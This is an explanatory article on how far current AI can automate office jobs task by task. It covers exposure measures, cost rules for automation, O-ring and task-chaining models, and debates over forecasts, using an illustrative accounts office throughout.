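# Automating office jobs task by task: exposure measures and the evidence on current AI

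## Jobs, tasks and what exposure means

Office automation is the transfer of clerical, administrative and professional work from people to machines. From the 1970s on, computers took over much of the calculating and record-keeping that bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators used to do. Large language models, the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that read and write text, have since extended automation to work that older software could not handle, such as drafting a report or answering a letter. Economists who study how far this can go usually split a job into tasks and ask whether AI could do each one, or could help a person do it much faster. They call this the task's exposure to AI. Much of the public argument is about whether office work requires an AI as broadly capable as a person, or only one that does enough separate tasks acceptably and cheaply.

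A task is a unit of work with a recognisable result, such as reconciling an account, and an occupation is a bundle of tasks. A plumber, for example, fixes pipes but also diagnoses problems, prices jobs, orders parts and deals with customers (Autor and Thompson 2026, *Beyond Job Displacement*). A skill is a capability that a worker applies to tasks, and only tasks produce output (Autor 2013, *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*). The distinction matters because a machine can take over a task without having the worker's other skills. At airport check-in, machines now issue boarding passes and assign seats. Agents still rebook passengers who have missed a flight, and computers make that work quicker.

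### Where the task lists come from

The standard list of tasks for the United States is O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free public database that the North Carolina Department of Commerce develops with a grant from the US Department of Labor. It divides the labour market into 1,016 occupational titles and holds full data on 923 of them. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) counts 18,796 occupation-task pairs for those 923 occupations in version 30.2, released in February 2026, or about twenty tasks per occupation. Researchers count pairs because the same wording sometimes appears under several occupations. The total changes slightly with each release, and the August 2026 version has 18,838 statements (O*NET, *Task Statements*).

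O*NET, for example, lists 28 tasks for *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, an occupation of 1.6 million American workers. Clerks code documents according to company procedures, match order forms with invoices, reconcile bank records, prepare trial balances, and deposit cash and checks. The tasks vary a good deal in scope. One covers filing, answering telephones and handling routine correspondence, while another covers only comparing computer printouts with manually kept journals. Some are dated, such as operating ten-key calculators, typewriters and copy machines.

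Workers in each occupation, along with occupational experts, rate the tasks for relevance, importance and frequency. In the database, a task is core if at least 67% of respondents find it relevant and its average importance rating is 3.0 or more, and supplemental otherwise.

None of these ratings gives a task's time share, the fraction of an occupation's working time that the task takes. In principle the sum is easy:

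time share = (times a year × hours each time) ÷ (the same product, added up over all the occupation's tasks)

The sum needs both how often workers do a task and how long it takes. As Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) point out in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, the survey behind the database asks about frequency, on a scale that runs up to hourly or more, but not about duration. They therefore assume that every task in an occupation takes equally long each time it comes up. That is a strong assumption for some office work. If a clerk runs a two-minute check every working day and spends two full days once a month on a report, the method gives the check about twenty times the weight of the report, even though the check takes about forty minutes a month and the report takes sixteen hours. Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that their method may give too little weight to rare, long tasks.

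### Routine and nonroutine work

Most economists who sort tasks by what a machine can do start from the definitions in Autor, Levy and Murnane's *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). A task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them into a program. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had remarked that people know more than they can tell, and this is true of nonroutine tasks, which people can do well without being able to explain how.

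Whether a task is routine in this sense depends little on how boring or repetitive it is. Autor and colleagues counted both reading a handwritten check and driving through city traffic as nonroutine, although millions of people drive in traffic every day. Combining this distinction with one between manual and cognitive work (the handling of information) gives four kinds of task, with a separate prediction about how computers affect each.

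| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service such as a bank teller's. Computers replace much of the labour. | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing others. Computers make the worker more productive. |
| Manual | Picking, sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers replace much of the labour. | Cleaning, truck driving. Computers make little difference either way. |

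Routine clerical work was the first office work that computers took over, and the definition of "routine" largely explains why. Computers are good at carrying out stored instructions exactly and at working on symbols. Bookkeeping already followed written procedures and dealt in figures and codes, so a programmer had little to work out before writing the program. Programmers had no such starting point for a manager's judgement about whom to promote. The rest of the explanation is that the real price of computing power fell more than a trillion-fold over the twentieth century.

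This reversed an older pattern. Nineteenth-century office technology created huge numbers of clerking jobs because it multiplied the information that firms wanted to process, and people still had to do the processing. Computers multiplied the information again, but they could also process it.

The same technology could affect jobs differently on two floors of one building. In *Upstairs, Downstairs*, Autor, Levy and Murnane studied a large bank that began processing images of checks instead of the paper checks. Downstairs, where clerks processed deposits, computers replaced people in the core tasks. Upstairs, where staff dealt with exceptions, the technology reshaped the jobs quite differently.

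For decades, software could automate only the office tasks whose steps, branches and exceptions a programmer could specify in advance. Autor and Thompson argue that modern AI has removed this limit because it learns from examples, including rules that no one has ever put into words. This opens nonroutine cognitive tasks to automation. It also opens the parts of routine work that earlier software couldn't handle, which may matter just as much in an ordinary office. For example, the rule for coding an invoice has always been simple, but a person was often still needed because the invoice might arrive as a crooked scan, in an unfamiliar layout, or with a product name that matched nothing on the purchase order.

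### An accounts office

The example below uses an invented accounts office of ten clerks, each working forty hours a week. The figures are illustrative, but each line corresponds to a task O*NET lists for bookkeeping clerks.

| Task | Time share | Hours a week (of 400) | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering and coding invoices | 30% | 120 | Routine cognitive |
| Reconciling accounts | 20% | 80 | Routine cognitive |
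| Drafting reports | 15% | 60 | Part routine, part nonroutine cognitive |
| Routine correspondence | 15% | 60 | Mostly routine cognitive |
| Exceptions and disputes | 15% | 60 | Nonroutine cognitive |
| Handling paper | 5% | 20 | Manual |

Coding an invoice means assigning it to the right account and department. Reconciling an account means comparing two records of the same money, usually the firm's ledger and the bank's statement, and explaining every difference. Exceptions are cases that fit no rule, such as an invoice with no matching order or a supplier who says a payment never arrived. Handling paper means opening post, scanning, filing and taking checks to the bank. The shares describe the office as a whole. One clerk may spend the entire week on invoices while another handles only disputes, so AI taking over the invoices would affect them differently.

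### Exposure, adoption, augmentation, automation and job loss

People often use these five terms interchangeably, and a headline that reports one as another can be wrong by a wide margin.

Exposure is the degree to which AI could technically speed up or do a task, or an occupation's tasks. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) ask whether access to a language model would cut the time a task takes by at least half with no loss of quality. Their rubric became the benchmark for later work. They deliberately leave open whether AI would help the worker or replace her. Mouchel and colleagues likewise warn against reading exposure as displacement, actual adoption or a wage forecast. According to Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, two widely used exposure measures do not capture deployment or job loss.

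Adoption is the actual use of AI for a task. The accounts office could have 120 exposed hours of invoice work every week and use no AI, perhaps because its ledger software accepts no input from other programs or because no one has got round to it. Firms also automate a task only where a machine is cheaper than a worker, so adoption depends on wages as well as on the technology. Autor gives the example of Nissan, which had the same technology available in Japan and India but used robots heavily in its Japanese car factories and sparingly in its Indian ones, where wages were about a tenth as high.

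An office that adopts AI can use it for augmentation or automation. In augmentation, a person still does the task, with AI's help. For example, a clerk might ask a chatbot to draft a letter to a supplier, then rewrite it and send it. In automation, AI does the task, though a person may check the result. For example, software might code and post incoming invoices while a clerk checks a sample each week.

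The border between the two is blurry in practice. Suppose software proposes a code for each invoice and a clerk approves the code. Officially, she only checks it, but if checking properly means reading the whole invoice, she is still doing most of the task, and the office saves less time than its description of the system suggests.

Automation also does not require a machine that can do everything the worker does. Autor and colleagues made this point in 2003 with the example of the cash machine. It took over many of the bank teller's functions even though it could not verify a signature or chat while counting out the money, because banks had found a way to hand over cash that required neither.

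Job loss can mean that an employer cuts posts or that people lose the posts they have. The first can happen without the second, since a firm can shrink an office by not replacing clerks who retire. If software took over all the invoice work in the example, it would free 120 hours a week, the working time of three clerks. The firm might then employ seven clerks, or it might keep all ten and clear its backlog of disputes or take on the books of another branch. Exposure scores cannot predict which will happen, because that depends on how much more work the firm wants done and what else the clerks can do. Past experience is also mixed. Autor and Thompson compare two American occupations that both looked highly vulnerable to computers around 1980. Employment of accounting clerks has since fallen, while employment of inventory clerks has grown.

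### Human level, general AI and superhuman AI

A different set of terms describes how good an AI system is, and how broadly.

Human level on a task means output that an employer or client would accept from a competent worker without edits. A bank reconciliation meets this standard if the finance manager would sign it off without changes. The standard is what that office ordinarily expects, which is well below the work of the best accountant in the country. It applies to one task at a time, so a system may reach it on reconciliations and fall far short on disputes. A task can be exposed even if a system does not reach human level on it. A draft that needs ten minutes of correction falls short of human level but may still halve the time that a report takes.

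General AI is a system that can do and learn nearly all the cognitive work that people can. Learning is the harder requirement. In the accounts office, a general AI would handle the disputes as well as the invoices, and if the firm moved it to the purchasing department, it would learn the work there much as a capable new employee does. Autor and Thompson similarly define transformative AI as systems that match or exceed people across all cognitive tasks.

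"Superhuman AI" can mean AI that is better than the best people in one field or in all of them. The first kind is not new. Chess programs have beaten the strongest players for decades, and Autor and Thompson observe that most tools, from chainsaws to pocket calculators, outperform people at the tasks they are made for. But a calculator that does arithmetic far better than any clerk can't deal with a supplier who says a payment never came. A system that outperformed the best people in every field would also have to be general.

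## The case that task-level ability is enough

Many people argue that firms could automate most office work long before anyone builds general AI, which by definition could do a clerk's work.

1. An office job divides into tasks, and the employer pays for the results of the tasks.
2. A firm replaces labour task by task, wherever a machine gives acceptable quality for less money.
3. Most office tasks start and finish as digital information, such as an email, a scanned invoice or a ledger entry, so software can do them without hands.
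4. The result has to be acceptable. It does not have to be the best possible.
5. Different tools can cover different tasks, so no single system has to cover all of them.
6. A firm can regroup the work that remains and share it among fewer people.

If all six premises hold, a firm could replace most of its office labour with systems that each fall far short of a person's general ability. In the accounts office described above, the premise about digital information is easy to grant, because handling paper takes 5% of the hours and nearly everything else arrives as a file or becomes one after a scan. The standard for acceptable work depends on who uses the result. A payment reminder has to be polite and name the right sum, whereas the auditor's figures all have to be right.

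It is less obvious that firms can regroup the remaining tasks so that fewer people do them, and automation saves wages only if they can. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, sorted about 19,000 O*NET tasks into 38 categories and had a language model estimate how much of each occupation's time goes to each category. One category took more than half the time in only 2% of occupations, so a tool that takes over one kind of work almost never takes over a whole job. Freund and Mann also assume that every worker has to do every task in the occupation, so whoever stays has to be good at the tasks the machine doesn't do. They remark that most economists are probably more productive at data analysis than at emailing, yet emailing remains part of the job.

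### The cheaper of labour and machines

Economists have a formal version of the premise that firms replace labour task by task. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, built a theory of growth around this choice. In models of this family, output comes from many tasks, and a worker can do each one, as can a machine once somebody has invented it. Suppose a worker costs *w* an hour and completes *a* units of a task in that time, while a machine costs *r* an hour and completes *m* units. One unit then costs *w* ÷ *a* by hand and *r* ÷ *m* by machine. The firm uses the machine when

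*r* ÷ *m* < *w* ÷ *a*, or, rearranged, *a* ÷ *m* < *w* ÷ *r*

A machine does a task more cheaply than a worker when the worker's speed advantage on that task is smaller than the ratio of the worker's hourly cost to the machine's. That ratio is the same for every task. If a clerk costs $30 an hour and the machine $3, the ratio is ten, and the machine is cheaper for every task on which the clerk is less than ten times as fast. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who developed this approach further, rank tasks by the worker's advantage. Better or cheaper machines take over more of the tasks in this ranking, while firms also create new tasks that people do better.

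The inequality does not depend on what the machine can do elsewhere. A program that can only code invoices takes over that task from the clerk, even if it does it worse, provided it is cheap enough. Zeira's main result was that countries with low productivity do not adopt innovations that save labour but need more capital, which fits the case of Nissan's Indian factories. The model also assumes that the cost of each task is independent of the others, which is false where one step feeds the next.

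### A rule for one office task

For a language model in an office, the hourly price of the machine is a small part of the cost. Someone usually has to check the output, and someone has to redo the work when it is wrong. A firm saves money by automating a task when

wage cost > AI cost + checking cost + (failure rate × cost of redoing the task)

At $30 an hour, a task that takes a clerk ten minutes costs $5 by hand. The table compares two invented cases in which the AI has the same cost in both and the clerk redoes every failed task from scratch.

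| | One minute of checking, 90% success | Five minutes of checking, 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Checking | $0.50 | $2.50 |
| Redoing failures | 10% × $5 = $0.50 | 50% × $5 = $2.50 |
| Total | $1.20 | $5.20 |
| Clerk alone | $5.00 | $5.00 |

The AI saves three quarters of the cost in one case and loses money in the other. Its price hardly matters in either, since halving it to ten cents would only cut the totals to $1.10 and $5.10.

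An AI that often fails can still be worth using if its work is quick to check. If checking a result takes one minute, the AI is worth using at any success rate above 14%, but if checking takes five minutes, that threshold rises to 54%. Bank reconciliations are among the easier tasks to check, because the two records either agree or they don't. A report summarising a quarter's spending is harder, because a reader can't tell whether it has left something out without going back to the figures.

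The rule assumes that the check catches every failure. Suppose instead that two invoices in a hundred go through with an unnoticed mistake, and that each mistake costs $200 to fix later. That adds an average of $4 per invoice, which raises the cost in the good case from $1.20 to $5.20. But if clerks also let through one mistake in a hundred invoices, the cost of doing an invoice by hand rises from $5 to $7, and the AI is cheaper again. A fair comparison has to include both rates of unnoticed error, and many offices have never measured their own.

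The rule also leaves out the cost of setting the system up. Suppose connecting the AI to the ledger and testing it costs $50,000. The accounts office spends 120 hours a week on 720 invoices and, in the good case, saves $3.80 on each, so the system pays for itself in about 18 weeks. With the same costs, it would take about 25 years to pay for itself on a task the office does ten times a week. Much of the disagreement about how far task-by-task automation can go is about how many office tasks are as frequent as the invoices and how many are as infrequent as the second task.

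### From one task to the office

The four obvious tasks to automate in the accounts office are entering and coding invoices, reconciling accounts, drafting reports, and handling routine correspondence. Together they take 80% of the time, or 320 of the 400 hours a week. Suppose AI does all four, and checking its work takes a tenth of the time the tasks used to take.

- Exceptions, disputes and paper: 80 hours, as before
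- Checking the four automated tasks: 32 hours
- Total: 112 hours, or 28% of the original 400

At forty hours each, that is 2.8 clerks for output that used to take ten. No system had to handle disputes or open the post, and a different product could do each of the four tasks.

The figure is a little optimistic, because it includes time for checking items but not for redoing the ones that fail. If one in ten fails, as in the good case above, the clerks spend another 32 hours a week doing those items by hand, which brings the total to 144 hours, or 3.6 clerks. The figure also assumes that output stays the same, but an office that can process invoices more cheaply may end up with more of them.

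The remaining job is different because exceptions and disputes now take 60 of its 112 hours, more than half, compared with 15% of the week before. Freund and Mann estimated who gains and loses from this kind of shift when language models automate information-processing tasks. Clerks who chose the work because they excelled at processing records lose their advantage, tend to leave for their next-best occupation and suffer large wage losses. Those better with customers or at coordinating other people stay and earn more. The largest gains go to people who had avoided the occupation because they were poor at the part the machine now does.

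### Not necessary, or already sufficient

The argument can support the claim that automating most office work does not require general or superhuman AI, and the separate claim that present models are good enough to do it. In 2019 a person could easily have believed the first claim while seeing that no existing program could draft a passable report.

Eric Drexler made a similar argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), though his subject was the safety of very advanced AI, not office jobs. He argued that a collection of specialised systems, each calling on others, could meet the demand for AI services, and he argued against the usual picture of advanced AI as a single agent with a mind-like breadth of ability. By his account, people value AI for the services it performs, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and care about how good and reliable each service is and how hard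 it is to get. He thought it safe to assume that "no particular AI service will require all potential AI competencies".

Drexler's account still requires some general ability, because an economy that keeps needing new services must be able to develop them. He included that ability among the services, and wrote that the "C" in his "comprehensive AI services" was effectively equivalent to the "G" in artificial general intelligence. In his view, a whole system of development and deployment can have general ability without any one program having it. An accounts office needs little of this ability, since most of its tasks already exist and change slowly.

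On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that AI should automate white-collar tasks within five years even if progress stalled completely and the models never acquired general intelligence. He added that this would be worth the money even if developers had to feed every task to the model by hand. His colleague Sholto Douglas agreed that current algorithms were sufficient, provided that developers had enough of the right kinds of data.

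Douglas claimed that present training methods are enough, but developers would still have to train new models on records of office work that mostly do not exist in usable form. The sources he imagined ranged up to recordings of every screen in America. He also pointed out that long tasks can be easier to judge than short ones, because a finished website either works or goes down. The economic half of his claim is easier to check. At the $30 an hour used above, America's 1.6 million bookkeeping clerks would cost about $96 billion a year. A task that took 5% of their time would be worth $4.8 billion a year, which would pay for collecting a great deal of training data.

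In the same conversation Douglas said that a "drop-in white collar worker" was very likely within two years and almost certain within five. This is a different prediction, because a worker that a firm can place in any desk job and that adapts without help is close to general AI. The forecast therefore does not show that task-level ability is enough.

The same caution applies to the best-known forecast from the industry. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He expected companies to move from using AI to help people to using it to do the job, perhaps within a couple of years. The forecast assumes continued progress. He repeated the prediction about entry-level jobs in a January 2026 essay (Fortune, 2026), which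 called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" (Lichtenberg, 2026). Such a substitute would be very different from a set of tools that each do one task acceptably.

Amodei's later statements have been mixed. In May 2026 he suggested that when AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill people's time and makes them about ten times as productive. This reasoning also works task by task, but it is more hopeful than the 2.8-clerk calculation because it lets output grow instead of holding it fixed. In June he said that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". According to Briefly's *Stop calling it inevitable*, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft expects full automation of most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months.

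Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, disagrees with his chief executive about the pace. He argued in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment, which stood at 4.2% in June, and he did not expect AI to make it noticeably higher a year later. One of his reasons, as Lichtenberg reports it, is that Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in O*NET. This is evidence against AI being a general substitute for labour, but much weaker evidence against the argument from tasks, which does not depend on any occupation disappearing entirely. In the accounts office, AI leaves two of the six tasks unchanged, and the firm can still manage with about three clerks.

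### Are the tools already general?

A sceptic could reply that this argument just relabels general ability as task-level ability. The systems that now do office tasks are mostly large language models, and one such model can code an invoice, draft a report and answer a supplier in Portuguese. If office automation took off only when models became this broad, it did need general ability.

General AI requires the ability to learn as well as breadth. Drexler argued for separating competence from the capacity to learn because a computer system can have either without the other. A model may have passable ability at thousands of tasks and still be unable to get better at any of them with practice.

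The sceptic is right about the economics, though. Drexler expected that services such as translation and aircraft design would run on substantially distinct systems, but the market has moved a long way towards single broad models. The reason is set-up cost. If each of a bookkeeping clerk's 28 O*NET tasks needed its own $50,000 system, automating them all would cost $1.4 million, for an office of ten whose wage bill is about $600,000 a year. If one broad model could do them all, and each task needed only $1,000 worth of instructions and testing, the total would be $28,000. These figures are invented, but the difference in scale is plausible. Separate narrow tools could in principle cover an accounts office, but a broad model makes automation worthwhile for an office that small, and for the many tasks that nobody would write special software for.

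### Learning on the job

A more damaging objection is that current models don't learn on the job as employees do over months. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Douglas and Bricken, raised it in a June 2025 post on the site of his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools for his own production work, such as tidying automatic transcripts and choosing clips to post. These are short, self-contained tasks with text input and output, and he rated the models five out of ten at them. He thought the trouble was that they did not improve. When he rewrote a model's bad paragraph and explained why, its next suggestions got better, but by the end of the session it had lost everything it had learned about his taste.

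The usual way to carry lessons from one task to the next is to write them down and give them to the model each time. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next one written notes. He concluded that if AI progress stopped immediately, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear, even with more training data. He gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, including chasing missing invoices, and that it could learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032.

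Later that year Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, described a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model for it. Patel argued that nobody would, because it does not pay to build a training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides and then another for that laboratory's next small task, and that people are valuable because they need no such process. In the terms of the cost rule, the set-up cost is high and the task comes up too rarely to repay it.

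Drexler had replied to this kind of objection six years earlier. People learn individually, but machines can pool what they learn. A fleet of a thousand self-driving cars gathers experience a thousand times as fast as one car, and each car bears a thousandth of the training cost. An AI that codes invoices for ten thousand firms would similarly see more odd invoices in a week than a clerk sees in a career. Patel accepts this for common tools such as web browsers, but he argues that people underrate how many skills are specific to one company. For those skills, there is no experience from other companies to pool.

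Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned the objection on other grounds in the comments on Patel's June post. He thought that ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve the podcast tasks, but that no company had yet made this an easy-to-use feature. Models learn less than people do from each example and are worse at judging their own work, but he saw both as differences of degree that were already shrinking. One of the writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028. Greenblatt still agreed with Patel that massive white-collar automation was unlikely without further progress, so his reply does little to support Douglas and Bricken.

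The more direct reply is that a firm can automate tasks without an AI that can do an employee's whole job. In the accounts office, the remaining clerks still handle the exceptions, which nobody proposed to automate. They have the unwritten knowledge needed to do so, for example that a certain supplier always quotes the wrong order number. Patel expects AI to automate many tasks even if progress stalls. His objection applies mainly to the step from automating tasks to replacing employees.

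The reply is partly right, but routine cases depend on unwritten knowledge too, not just the exceptions. Say the finance manager tells a clerk in passing that one supplier's bills now belong to the marketing budget. The clerk remembers and gets every later invoice right, while the AI gets them wrong until somebody adds the change to its instructions. An office makes hundreds of such small changes a year. Either someone keeps the instructions up to date, which is new work, or the failure rate stays high and checking stays slow. Newer models have overtaken the 2025 models Patel was judging, and greater ability on each attempt lowers the failure rate, but it cannot supply a fact that the model was never given.

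This would also explain why so many forecasts concern entry-level jobs. A new recruit knows little about the firm, so an AI that knows equally little is at less of a disadvantage. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen suggest something similar in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), that AI may replace workers who rely on codified knowledge, the kind learned from books, before it replaces those who rely on experience.

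Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object on grounds of reliability and time. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan notes that an AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. He also distinguishes what a model can do from what it does reliably. The cost rule already accounts for reliability through the failure rate and the minutes of checking, so a supporter of the task argument can accept this point and ask what those two numbers are. The bar exam point is harder to accommodate, because a high score on something resembling the task may be weak evidence of either number.

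Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue more broadly in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI is a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet. The Carnegie Endowment places them among "the patient", who expect AI to displace and complement labour over several decades. Patel rejects the idea that AI is merely slow to spread. He argues that firms hire skilled immigrants who become useful almost at once, and that an AI with human abilities would be easier to take on because it could read the firm's entire message archive in minutes. He takes the labs' small revenues as proof that the abilities are missing. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and in December 2025 he put the labs' revenue four orders of magnitude lower.

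Revenue is a rougher guide to what AI can do than Patel allows. In the worked example, the AI's fee is twenty cents for a task worth five dollars, so even complete automation would bring the labs only a twenty-fifth of the wages it replaced. That leaves most of the ten-thousand-fold gap between revenue and wages unexplained. Patel would attribute the rest to what the models cannot do, while Narayanan and Kapoor would attribute it mostly to the time firms take to turn a model into a dependable product and reorganise around it. If an office still employs ten clerks, Patel would take that as evidence that AI cannot yet do their work, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the clerks to stay for years even if it could.

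## Why a job can survive the automation of most of its tasks

The estimate of 2.8 clerks for the accounts office comes from adding up hours. It assumes that automating one task leaves the others unchanged, and that the firm wants no more bookkeeping when bookkeeping gets cheaper. Economists have objected to both assumptions. If they are right, the office may save less time than estimated, or it may save the time and find other uses for it.

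### Tasks that multiply each other's value

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, worked out what happens when a mistake in any one of several tasks can spoil the whole product. He named the theory after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In its simplest form, the qualities of the tasks multiply:

value of the output = quality of task 1 × quality of task 2 × … × quality of the last task

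In O-ring theory, the quality of each task is a number between 0 and 1. If nine of ten tasks are done perfectly and the tenth is done at half quality, the average quality is 95%, but the output is worth only half as much as it would be if all ten were perfect. Adding workers doesn't help, because the theory assumes that a firm cannot replace one highly skilled worker with several less skilled ones, as the encyclopedia entry *O-Ring Theory* explains.

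In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) consider a worker with fixed hours in this setting. When a machine takes over one of her tasks, she spreads the freed hours over her remaining tasks and does them better, which they call the focus mechanism. Suppose a clerk spends ten hours a week on each of four tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time she gives it. If a machine takes over one task and does it as well as she did, she has 13⅓ hours for each of the other three. Each gets a third better, so the value of the output is multiplied by 4/3 × 4/3 × 4/3, or about 2.4. If we only added up her tasks, we would see just the loss of a quarter of her work.

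A worker's pay can therefore rise while machines take over part of her job. Gans and Goldfarb also conclude that exposure scores that add up tasks overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other in this way.

It is doubtful how far this applies to clerks. Paying a supplier is a small O-ring process, because the name, the amount and the bank details all have to be right. But a clumsy payment reminder does no harm to a bank reconciliation. The focus mechanism also requires work that improves with more time, and somebody willing to pay for the improvement. A lawyer may win more cases by spending twice as long on strategy, but a clerk who does the same with a dispute over a $300 invoice will recover $300 at most. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans expects human judgement to remain a bottleneck (a task that people must still do and that limits what the whole job can produce) in medicine and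 management. He thinks displacement may be more direct in clerical work.

### Steps in a chain

Office tasks often depend on the results of earlier ones, even in jobs where overall quality isn't the product of the quality of every task. At the end of the month, an AI in an accounts office might code the last invoices, reconcile the accounts, draft the report and write to suppliers about any discrepancies. If each step has an independent 90% chance of being right, all four will be right only 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

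That looks like a reason to keep a person between the steps. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show why a firm may prefer not to. In their model, a firm can have a person do a step by hand, have AI do it and a person check it, or let AI run several steps in a row while a person checks only the last. They call such a run a chain. If the result is wrong, the AI tries again, so

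expected time for a chain = time to check the last step once ÷ (all the steps' success rates, multiplied together)

If AI completes each of four steps correctly 90% of the time, a person who checks only the final result makes 1.5 checks on average, compared with 4.4 for a person who checks every step. Checking only at the end means more repeated attempts, because errors compound along the chain, but the firm saves more on checking than it loses on those attempts.

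Demirer and colleagues give an example in which AI should do even a step that it does badly.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | AI success rate | Cheapest way on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 25 | 25 | 95% | By hand, 25 |
| Middle | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | By hand, 6 |
| Last | 8 | 4 | 90% | AI, 4.4 |

If the firm chooses the fastest method for each step separately, the work takes 35.4 units of time. If AI runs all three steps and a person checks only the last, it takes 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6. The AI gets all three steps right in only about one run in four, but the work still takes less than half as long because each failed run adds only one short check.

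Whether a firm gives a step to AI therefore depends partly on the steps next to it. In another of their examples, a firm chains two adjacent steps that AI does fairly well. When a step that AI does badly separates the same two steps, the firm uses no AI at all. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of such measures, concludes that a score that treats tasks as independent will misidentify which jobs are at risk.

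The saving depends on a final check that catches every earlier mistake. A reconciliation will catch a payment that the AI recorded as $910 when the bank recorded $190, but not an invoice that the AI charged to the wrong department, because the amount is still correct. If the checker has to go back through all four steps each time, the chain needs the equivalent of 6.1 single checks, more than checking step by step would need. The model also treats each new attempt as independent of the last, but an AI that lacks a fact about the firm will make the same mistake every time.

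To look for chains, Demirer and colleagues combined human ratings of which O*NET tasks are exposed with records of what people used Claude for, and had a language model put each occupation's tasks in their usual order. Tasks that people gave to AI came in runs averaging 1.45 tasks, which is short but longer than random shuffling produced. A task was also about four to six percentage points more likely to go to AI if the one next to it did, after they allowed for differences between occupations or types of task. They found no clear sign among O*NET occupations that scattered exposed tasks reduce the use of AI, but they did find one in 525 business processes whose steps practitioners had written down in order. These results are correlations. The records of Claude use date from 2025 or earlier, so firms may well run longer chains by now.

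Passing work between people also takes time, because the recipient has to learn what has happened so far. Demirer and colleagues give the example of a professor who wipes the board herself. A cleaner would cost less per minute, but fetching one mid-lecture would cost more than the wiping. In the accounts office, the AI would pass on only the cases it couldn't settle, and a clerk would have to reconstruct each one. If that added a quarter to the 60 hours a week that exceptions take, the office would need 15 more hours. AI may also shorten handovers by summarising a case before passing it on, so the model yields no general prediction about whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

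### How tightly a job's tasks hold together

One reason some jobs stay whole is the cost of splitting their tasks between AI and a person. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models this cost for a job with two tasks, where AI can either help with one task or do it alone while a person does the other. In a weak bundle, separation costs little, so AI takes over one task and the worker keeps only the other. Workers then lose out if customers don't buy much more when the price falls. In a strong bundle, separation costs a lot, so the worker keeps selling the whole service with AI's help.

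In *The task is not the job*, an article in the newsletter Silicon Continent, Garicano gives three reasons why a bundle of tasks can be strong, meaning hard to split up. First, sometimes nobody can predict which tasks a customer will need. A manager at a Chinese customer service company told one of his co-authors that separating routine queries from delicate ones would mean switching between AI and people too often. Second, some tasks make a worker better at others. For example, a radiologist who has spoken to the patient reads the scan better. Third, when several contributors produce one result, it can be hard to tell who is responsible for a mistake, so clients and regulators want a person to answer for the whole result.

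He contrasts two occupations that both work with spreadsheets. Official projections show the number of American accountants and auditors growing by 5% by 2034, and bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks falling by 6%. Accountants apply tax law to a particular client and sign audits that banks rely on, while clerks record transactions and reconcile ledgers, tasks he considers a weak bundle. These are forecasts, so they support his argument only weakly.

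The accounts office is probably less loosely bundled than he suggests. While coding invoices, clerks pick up much of the unwritten knowledge that helps them settle disputes. If AI does the coding, they never learn it. The firm would save time on invoices but lose a little of that time on disputes.

A bigger weakness of the theory is that it's easier to call a job a strong bundle after it has survived than to identify one beforehand. Before online booking, a travel agent's knowledge of fares and hotels could have looked inseparable from their advice. Bundles can also weaken. According to a summary from Princeton, Garicano's theory implies that if coordination costs fall, AI will do more of the tasks and leave only shells of jobs. Coy reports in *May Your Job Be Messy* that Garicano also speaks of an "autonomy threshold", below which AI assists people and above which it takes over. Messier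 work has a higher threshold.

### Which tasks the machine takes

Even if a job survives, different people may end up doing it. Like Freund and Mann, Autor and Thompson (2025) assume in *Expertise* that each worker must do all of a job's remaining tasks. They also assume that anyone who can do a difficult task can do any easier one. If software removes the easy tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people qualify and those who do earn more. If it removes the difficult tasks, more people can do the job and pay falls.

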